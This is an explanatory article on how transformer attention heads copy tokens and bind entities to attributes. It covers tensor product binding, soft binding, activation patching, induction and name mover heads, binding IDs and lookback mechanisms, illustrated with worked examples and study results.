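# How attention heads copy, rearrange and bind symbols in transformers

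## What binding and copying are, and what an attention head can do

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token's position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. The final vector at the last position gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most of the arithmetic in a layer runs on each position separately. Only the layer's attention heads move information between positions. Each head determines which earlier positions to read and what to bring from them, so whatever a model does with an earlier word depends on its heads.

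An attention head can copy, which means its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. This can make a name from the first line of a story appear again in the tenth. Variable binding, which is harder, means linking a variable or role to a particular value so that a later step can use the link to find or replace the value. In the text "Ann has the key, Bob has the map. What does Bob have?", both objects occur once and both are things a person can have, so a tendency to copy objects would not by itself favor "map" over "key". The model has to keep the link between Bob and the map. If Bob then trades the map for a lamp, the answer changes to "lamp".

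### Why a sum of word vectors loses the pairing

The cheapest way to store a sentence in a vector of fixed size is to add up the vectors of its words. Addition ignores order and grouping:

Ann + key + Bob + map = Ann + map + Bob + key

So the story above and the story in which Ann has the map get the same vector, and no later computation can distinguish them. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces a simple form of the problem back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The problem is usually called the "superposition catastrophe", and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) gives it as one reason researchers added an explicit binding operation to their vector codes.

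*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) introduced the best-known such operation. The paper describes a structure as a set of roles (places in the structure) and fillers (the items that occupy them), and gives each role and each filler a vector. The tensor product of a filler and its role is a table containing the product of each number in the filler's vector with each number in the role's vector. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

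In a small example, the role vector for "what Ann has" is (1, 0) and the one for "what Bob has" is (0, 1). The vector for key is (2, 1) and the vector for map is (1, 3). Key times Ann's role gives a table with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and map times Bob's role gives one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). If Ann has the map and Bob has the key, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the two stories now have different tables. Multiplying each row of the first table by Bob's role vector, entry by entry, and adding along the row gives (1, 3), which is the vector for map.

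With role vectors this simple, the table is just two separate storage slots. Other role vectors can spread every binding across all the numbers in the table, and Smolensky proved when retrieval still works. If the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, each role has a retrieval vector that recovers its filler exactly. Using the role vector itself is simpler, but it retrieves the right filler alone only if the roles are orthogonal (at right angles, with a dot product of zero). Otherwise the result also includes other fillers, each in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its role and the right one when the role vectors have equal length. For example, if Ann's role is changed to (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with Bob's is 0.6, retrieving with Bob's role vector gives the map plus 0.6 of the key. The retrieval vector (−0.75, 1) still gives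 the map alone, but it has to be computed first.

Using n independent roles requires at least n units. Roles that are too general can also lose track of which items belong together, as Smolensky illustrates with pairs of letters. If the roles are "first" and "second", storing ab and cd together gives the same total as storing ad and cb. Similarly, the general roles "owner" and "possession" would give two owners and two possessions in the Ann and Bob example, but no pairing between them, so the role has to be specific to Bob. For the letters, Smolensky uses a neighbour as the role, binding a to "stands before b".

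### The residual stream and the two parts of a head

Whether a transformer can do anything similar depends on how its heads read and write. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since. It may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other, and what one head writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Space is still limited, because the neurons that process each position far outnumber the stream's dimensions.

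From the stream, a head computes three vectors at each position by multiplying with learned matrices. The query stands for what the position looks for, the key for what a position offers for matching, and the value for what the head sends when the two match. (These keys have nothing to do with the one Ann holds, which appears in quotation marks from here on.) The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

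Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. For each position, the head takes the dot product of the position's query with every key and divides by √d_k, which stops the scores from growing with d_k. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's result is the weighted average of the values, which a final matrix writes back into the stream. In language models that predict the next token, each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

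Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the query-key circuit, which sets where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the output-value circuit, which sets what the head writes. If the output-value circuit maps a token's vector to a higher probability for that same token, the head copies whatever it attends to. In a one-layer model without per-position neurons, Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. They inferred this from the matrices having mostly positive eigenvalues, which they call strong evidence but not proof.

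A single head is also limited because where it reads and what it writes are separate factors. If it raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models. These are small binding failures, of the same kind as the one with Ann and Bob.

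Heads in later layers can do better because they read a stream that earlier heads have already changed. At the position of "map", the stream initially contains only the word and its position. Suppose a first-layer head attends from there to "Bob" and adds information about Bob to the stream. A second-layer head can then compute its key at that position from the information about Bob and its value from "map". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head changes a key. If another first-layer head copies "Bob" from the question to the final position, where the answer must appear, it changes the query, which is called Q-composition. With both, the query and key match on Bob, and the second-layer head copies "map" to the final position. In V-composition, the second head moves information that the first head has already moved, so the two act like a single head with a longer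 reach.

The architecture permits this wiring, but trained models may use something else. K-composition does occur in practice, though. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, relied on it in the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

### Attention as soft binding

Without the softmax, this lookup matches Smolensky's tables exactly. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) removes the softmax from the attention formula and rearranges the rest, so that the output is a table multiplied by the query. The table is the sum of each value times its key, which is a tensor product representation with keys as roles and values as fillers. One difference is that Smolensky's designer knows the structure in advance and picks the role vectors, whereas a transformer learns all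 of its vectors in training.

With the softmax put back, the match is looser. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, calls this operation soft binding. The query acts as a cue for a role, and the head returns a blend of fillers weighted by how well their roles fit the cue. According to Dhayalkar, the blend comes close to a true lookup when the keys are nearly orthogonal, attention falls on few positions, and normalization keeps the geometry of the vectors stable.

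The story of Ann and Bob shows why the first two matter. Let the key at "key" be (1, 0) for Ann and the key at "map" be (0, 1) for Bob, and let the query about Bob be (0, 5), with the scaling already done. The scores are 0 and 5. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, "map" gets a weight of 148.4/149.4, or about 0.993, and "key" gets about 0.007. The head's output is almost purely the map. Now tilt Ann's key towards Bob's, keeping its length at 1:

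| Cosine between the two keys | Scores for "map" and "key" | Weight on "map" | Weight on "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 5 and 3 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 5 and 4.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a cosine of 0.6, the tensor product returns 0.6 of the wrong filler for each unit of the right one, while the softmax returns about 0.135. Doubling the length of the query vector reduces the error further, because the scores become 10 and 6 and the weight on "map" goes back up to 0.982. Longer text lowers the weight. A score of 5 against a hundred other positions at 0 gets a weight of only about 0.6.

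*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the advantage of the softmax. It treats retrieval as a signal (the right value) plus noise (what leaks in from overlapping keys), and assumes random keys and values. Without the softmax's exponential, the ratio of noise to signal is about N/d_k for N stored pairs and keys of length d_k, so the keys need about as many dimensions as there are pairs. With the exponential and the usual scaling, the ratio is about N/exp(2(√d_k − 1)). For a thousand pairs and keys of length 64, the ratio is roughly 16 without the exponential and less than 0.001 with it. Keys in a trained model are not random, however, and two people who appear in the same sort of sentence may well get similar keys.

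Soft binding looks weakest when a value has to be replaced. Schlag and colleagues note that a standard transformer stores its key-value pairs unchanged and only appends new ones. When Bob trades the map for a lamp, the old pair stays. If both pairs have the same key, the head returns an equal mix of the map and lamp values, unless something else in the keys or the query marks the newer pair.

Dhayalkar also suggests that language models sometimes swap variables or contradict themselves because roles overlap. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual synthesis that proposes measurements of role-filler separation without running them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given head in a given model binds anything.

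### Finding out what a head causes

An attention map plots a head's attention weights as a grid, with one row for each reading position. Some maps are easy to read, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they show where a head reads and not what it writes. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to a default token when nothing matches, where the value is so small that the head moves almost nothing. Heads also compose, so a position may matter because of what an earlier head wrote there and hardly at all because of its own word. Elhage and colleagues do defend maps in part, arguing that a head that acts alone is straightforward to interpret.

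Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute that followed the early maps. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention could still have some explanatory value despite such results, and distinguished whether an explanation is plausible from whether it is faithful to what the model computes. Much of this early work studied text classifiers rather than models that generate text.

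Two more recent papers also suggest that the attention a position receives may not show how much it affects the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. The position for 31 had the largest causal effect on the output, though it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head the paper tabulates. The position for 11 was one of the two most attended, but not one of the ten with the largest causal effects. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed every head in several small language models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%, with no benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B. This is limited evidence, because they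 confirmed the rise only at a distance of 5 tokens, while the lack of benefit was at distances of 40 to 90, and because changing every head uniformly reveals little about any particular head.

Ablation is a more direct method, which removes a component's output and tests whether the model still does the task. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. With either method, a head can matter for many reasons. For example, removing a head that tracks whether the text is in English may make the model worse at answering the question about Bob.

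Activation patching narrows this down by replacing an internal activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method using two prompts and three runs. For Ann and Bob, we would first run the model on a source prompt in which the objects are swapped, so that the right answer is "key", and save the activations. We would then run it on the original prompt, where the answer is "map". Finally, we would run the original prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "key", that output carries information that distinguishes the two stories.

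The result depends on how the prompts differ. Swapping the objects tests for the object's identity. Keeping the story and asking about Ann instead also makes the right answer "key", but it changes the person in the question, so the patch can expose heads that carry the name. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model stores the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark.

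The direction of patching also matters. Patching activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two heads together, restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, while corrupting one does nothing. This second case occurs in some models, which contain backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual one. An important head can then look like a minor one, because the backup hides much of the effect of disabling it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

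Ordinary patching also can't show whether one head affects the output directly or through another head. Path patching can, because it lets the change reach only one chosen component, so it is the natural test for composition. Its results still depend on the experimenter's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or how the prompt is corrupted could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

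## Copying tokens from earlier in the text: induction heads and name mover heads

Induction heads continue sequences that a text repeats. After A B … A, they raise the probability of B. They rely on K-composition. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a two-layer model without MLP layers, where it needs one head in each layer.

Suppose each word is one token, and a story that mentioned "Mrs Dursley" has just repeated the word "Mrs". At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and copies its identity into the residual stream. The residual stream at "Dursley" then holds the word itself and, in another part, the information that "Mrs" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head computes its keys from the preceding word and its query from the current word, so the query at the new "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley". The head attends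 to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

A single layer can't do this because its attention scores depend only on the current token and the token it might attend to, and the word "Dursley" contains no information about what came before it. The two-head circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

### Testing for matching and copying

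Elhage and colleagues used only a head's weights to test whether it copies. From the output-value circuit, they computed a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token (the score that the final softmax turns into a probability). An eigenvector of this table is a combination of tokens that the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a head whose table has mostly positive ones probably copies. They applied the same test to the query-key circuit to check whether a head prefers positions whose preceding token matches the current one. The induction heads scored close to the maximum on both tests.

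The test can still mislead, because positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, attending to the first token might change the two logits by −1 and +2, and attending to the second might change them by −3 and +4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token makes that token less likely.

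Weights are hard to analyze this way in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour, as heads that score highly on both prefix matching and copying. To measure prefix matching, they fed each model a sequence of 25 random tokens four times in a row and averaged each head's attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The copying score measures how much of a head's boost to the logits goes to the token it attends to.

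However, two different mechanisms can produce the same induction behaviour and the same attention map in the induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of the second mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. If the first "Mrs" is at position 3, an early head attends to it from the new "Mrs" and copies its position, not the word. The induction head then turns 3 into 4 in its query and attends to position 4, where "Dursley" is. This is Q-composition, and Olsson and colleagues call it pointer arithmetic. The step from 3 to 4 is easy if the model represents position p as the point (cos pθ, sin pθ) on a circle, because rotating by θ always moves one position forward. This mechanism requires positions to be in the residual stream, and they aren't there in models that use position only when computing attention scores.

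### An abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, meaning that a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. They measured this improvement by how much lower the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, the gap was below 0.15 nats early in training and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability, on (geometric) average, at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed no induction heads and showed little of the improvement.

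Individual predictions changed in the way induction heads would change them. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone is weak evidence, but the ablations are stronger. In small models made only of attention layers, removing single heads showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with per-position neurons, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive of a majority share, since neurons can combine the outputs of several heads. For their full-scale models, of up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and only about 15 training snapshots per model, and they rated the evidence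 as correlational. They also thought it plausible that models learn at this point to compose heads in general, and that induction heads are just one result. Letting each key mix with the key before it gave even one-layer models the improvement, so induction is enough to produce the improvement, but large models may also use other mechanisms.

A more recent theory offers a reason for the abruptness, at least for the previous-token head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that must output the previous token at each position. They used Bayesian statistics to work out which attention pattern is most probable given the training data, after averaging over all weights that could produce it. They described the pattern with two numbers, one for how much the layer attends equally to everything and one for how much it attends only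 to the previous token.

With the softmax, the resulting landscape has two valleys, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. More data deepens the strong-copying valley, which becomes the deeper of the two near 300 training examples, so the best pattern jumps from weak to strong copying. Without the softmax, the layer first ignores the context, then attends to all of it equally, and then shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained in the usual way showed the same contrast, and their loss dropped suddenly near 300 examples only with the softmax.

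The setting is much simpler than a language model's. Lavie and colleagues gave the network the correct output at every position and let it attend in both directions. Their theory also concerns the size of the training set, while Olsson and colleagues observed a change during a training run. The theory shows that softmax attention can make copying appear suddenly, but it doesn't predict the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

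### Blending exact and partial matches

Trained induction heads do more than look for one matching token. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing trained heads' attention scores with idealized ones. For a previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For an induction head, exact matching on one token recovered only about 65%, and matching on two tokens added another 10%.

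D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give a formula for a head that uses longer contexts. In their construction, k first-layer heads copy the k preceding tokens into each position. A second-layer head then compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each earlier position s, and counts the places where they agree, o(s). Every earlier token gets a vote for being the next one:

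P(next token is m) = (sum of e^(β·o(s)) over positions s where m occurred) / (sum of e^(β·o(s)) over all s)

The number β sets how strict the matching is. Suppose k is 2. One earlier context matches on both tokens and was followed by X, and four others match on one token and were followed by Y. With β = 1, the exact match has weight e², or 7.4, and each partial match has weight e, or 2.7, so X gets a probability of 0.40. With β = 3, X gets 0.83. As β grows, the head approaches counting only exact matches.

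Counting only exact matches works badly when the text is short, because long contexts rarely repeat. N-gram models, which predict a word from counts of what followed the same few words before, have the same problem. One solution, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, mixes the predictions from longer and shorter contexts in fixed proportions. In the induction circuit, the proportions depend on the text. If no exact match exists, the whole prediction comes from partial matches, including those with a gap in the middle.

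A token that marks the beginning of the text can provide another kind of smoothing. If the head always gives this token the same score, the token adds the same small amount to the count of every possible next token. For example, if matching is strict and the vocabulary has five tokens, this might add 1 to each token's count. A continuation seen once after a context seen once would then get a probability of 2/6 instead of 1.

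To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences with a vocabulary of five, where each token depends on the previous two. Two-layer models, including standard ones, learned to copy the last two tokens in the first layer and to spread attention over full and partial matches in the second. When contexts that shared their latest token also tended to have similar continuations, a hand-built circuit with only two trainable parameters predicted as well as the fully trained models. The models also gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to a match on the token before it. It is not yet known whether heads in large language models use the same weighting, though Scherlis's result with two-token matches suggests that they may.

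### Copying words and copying meanings

Translation needs a different kind of match, because a word and its translation usually have different tokens and often a different number of them. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and also helped to translate, and they suggested that one mechanism did both. The translation head they showed had a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but a copying score of only 0.20. (Symbolic induction heads, which apply an abstract pattern such as ABA to new tokens, extend the idea in another direction.)

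In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that copying is largely divided between two sets of heads, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole words. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find the heads that copy whole words, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output just before the repeated word and patched it into a run where the word had not occurred earlier. Then they measured the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. If the patch raises it, the head probably carries the whole word and not just the next token. To find the heads that copy individual tokens, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

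Few heads ranked near the top on both measures. The token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while the heads that Feucht and colleagues call concept heads tended to attend to the end of the word. When Meta's Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to the final "ane".

Feucht and colleagues then used mean ablation to remove the top-ranked heads of either kind. The prompts contained a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the model had to complete with copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the two lesions had nearly opposite effects:

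| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

A model can still copy English words after either lesion because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Under the same lesion, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list expression.

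The division isn't perfect. One head in Llama-2-7b was the third-strongest token copier but also attended to word endings. The effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words. Still, removing heads provided causal evidence in models of a realistic size, which Olsson and colleagues lacked. The results also mean that searching only with random tokens would miss many of the heads that copy meaningful text.

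### Copying with selection

An induction head copies whatever followed the matching context earlier in the text, but other tasks require a model to choose between several candidates. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied one such task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because a word that is neither name can outrank both.

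Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards with path patching and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. In the order of the computation, its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, supply the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
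2. At the end of the text, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position.
3. Name mover heads, also at the end, use it in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name.

Name mover heads copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' output-value circuits, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The queries therefore determine which name is copied. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

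The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the name to avoid and a stronger one about its position. To find where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information lowered performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position lowered it less than 8% as much. So these early heads mostly pass on the position of "John" and very little about the name itself. The induction heads supply this position information here rather than predicting the next token.

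The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but the explanation is incomplete. Removing all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also searched for combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences as large as 87% of the original preference. They found other heads that lower the probability of the name they attend to, and suspect that these keep the model from giving a wrong answer too high a probability.

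### Why copying is not yet binding

The circuit excludes John because his name occurs twice, and his role as the giver of the drink plays no direct part. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary's good day between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model still ranked "Mary" higher in most cases, so it must use something besides simple duplication, but Wang and colleagues did not identify it. Still, if the model had linked Mary to the role of recipient, a second mention of her name should not have raised the error rate so much.

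Induction heads come closer to binding because they use one token to find another, but the link depends on the tokens' relative positions. In the text "Ann has the key, Bob has the map. Ann has the", matching the last two tokens doesn't determine which object to copy, because "has the" comes before both. Matching three tokens gives "key". If the text ends with "Ann still has the", matching three tokens also fails, because the last three tokens no longer include "Ann".

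Replacing a value is harder still, because the old pair stays in the text and the formula of D'Angelo and colleagues adds up earlier matches without giving recent ones more weight. If "Bob has the map" appears twice in a story and "Bob has the lamp" appears once after that, the head gives "map" twice the weight of "lamp" at the next "Bob has the".

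## Remembering who has what: how language models pair entities with attributes

Induction heads depend on repeated text. But after reading "Ann has the key, Bob has the map", many language models can answer "Who has the map?", even though "Bob" never follows "map" in the story. Because the story is new, the model has to store the pairing in the activations it computes as it reads, rather than retrieve it from its weights.

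Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with tags, which they call binding IDs. An entity (such as Bob) and its attribute (such as the map) receive the same tag, and the model answers a question about the entity by finding the attribute with the matching tag. In the story, "Ann" and "key" would have tag 0, and "Bob" and "map" would have tag 1. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that models simply add the tag to the word's representation:

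activation at the k-th entity e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the k-th attribute a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend only on the word and the b terms only on the pair's tag. Each tag has one vector for entities and another for attributes, so the model must treat b_E(1) and b_A(1) as a match even if the two vectors differ. Addition lost the pairing when all the words shared one vector, but here the sums stay separate because each word has its own position in the text.

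### Exchanging activations and tags

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. In a typical test, the text said that Alice lived in the capital city of France and Bob lived in the capital city of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived.

If the hypothesis is right, the only information in the activation at "France" that matters for the question is the country and tag 0. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. If the first country in another text is Peru, copying its activation over the one at "France" should make the model answer Lima for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. The swaps had this effect. They kept the other activations in the text fixed, so these could not adjust to the change. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the first person and the first country, the model gave the new capital for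 the new person. When asked about Alice, whose activation was now gone, it gave roughly equal probabilities to the possible answers.

The hypothesis also predicts position independence, because a model that matches tags should give the same answers wherever the tagged words are. LLaMA uses position only when it computes attention scores, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. They moved the two names past each other until they had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favored whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a bias and corrected for it in their accuracy figures.

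The most direct test changes the tags and leaves the words alone. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples. The countries themselves average out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this vector at the first country and subtracting it at the second should exchange their tags, so that Alice gets Bangkok and Bob gets Paris. The table gives the accuracy of the answers according to the original text:

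| Tags exchanged between | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is especially convincing because adding more vectors brought the right answers back, which wouldn't happen if the vectors merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

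Swapping the tags also affected later reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to work out which city a person lived in and then look up which color the resident of that city liked. Swapping one set of tags lowered accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28, and swapping both sets restored it almost completely.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. The IDs also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, accuracy was 0.88 using ID vectors from the same task, 0.80 using vectors from a task about favorite foods, and 0.71 using vectors from a task about colored shapes. Chance was 0.33. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar exchange at the question and leaves entities out when estimating the vectors.

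Feng and Steinhardt found at least one task where the model did not seem to use binding IDs. They gave tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. A second prompt swapped the letters. Copying only the activations at the end of "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt into the other almost always changed the letter the model chose. If the model had used binding IDs, this would have had no effect, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

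### The tag as an order number

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the tags for convenience, but models also seem to represent their order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts about seven boxes, beginning like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ending with "Box Z contains the". They collected activations at the box's letter in that final phrase and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them, regardless of their letters.

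Moving an activation along this direction changed the answer. In one example, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four gave "string", skipping "coat". Dai and colleagues attribute such repeats and gaps to each order number covering a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next.

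The direction tracks the order of the pairs, not the number of tokens before them. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" to the start of the text moves every box to a later token, but the filler's length barely correlated with the boxes' values along the direction. Dai and colleagues found similar order directions in Llama3-8B and in Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

This makes the tag less abstract than the name "binding ID" suggests. It doesn't depend on the particular words, but it seems to encode order, such as "first" or "second", rather than the fact that two things belong together. Dai and colleagues tested this by rewriting the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, for example by saying that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around. The order numbers of the objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. Matching order numbers therefore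 can't by themselves show that the coffee is in the box, although matching them does give the right answer in a list that introduces one object with each box.

Position independence is compatible with this account, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations only after the model had computed them, including the order numbers. They also built new tags by mixing the difference vectors. LLaMA-13b could use these tags when they were far enough apart, but it couldn't distinguish pairs whose tags were close together. This result also fits a scale of order numbers, on which neighboring pairs should be the easiest to confuse. Such confusion becomes important in longer lists.

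Dai and colleagues studied only activations in the question, and only questions that asked for the object. They did not determine how the model creates the order numbers or which components use them.

### Looking up the number, then the word

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to order numbers between the story and the answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character didn't fill it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered about 95% of such questions correctly.

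The central mechanism is the lookback, in which the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, goes next to the payload, which is content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at that token forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, attends where they match and retrieves the payload. An induction head is simpler because its query comes directly from the repeated token, so it needs no pointer copy.

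For a question about Bob and the bottle, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. At "beer", the model stores the order numbers of Bob and the bottle as an address, with the order number of the drink as the payload. The question supplies pointers with the numbers of Bob and the bottle, so the model retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
2. The model uses "first drink" as a new pointer, finds the drink with that number and retrieves the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

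A patching experiment supports the idea that the model retrieves an order number before the word. In the same story, the answer to the question is "coffee", the second drink. Another story has different drinks and puts the characters and containers in the opposite order, and its answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. If that activation held the word, the answer should become "tea". If it held only the order number, the answer should become "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story but not the correct answer to either question.

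Copying the activation at layers 34 to 52 gave "beer", and copying it after layer 56 gave "tea". The final token therefore carried the number for almost twenty layers before it carried the word. The binding lookback happened earlier, with the order numbers of the characters and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34 and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

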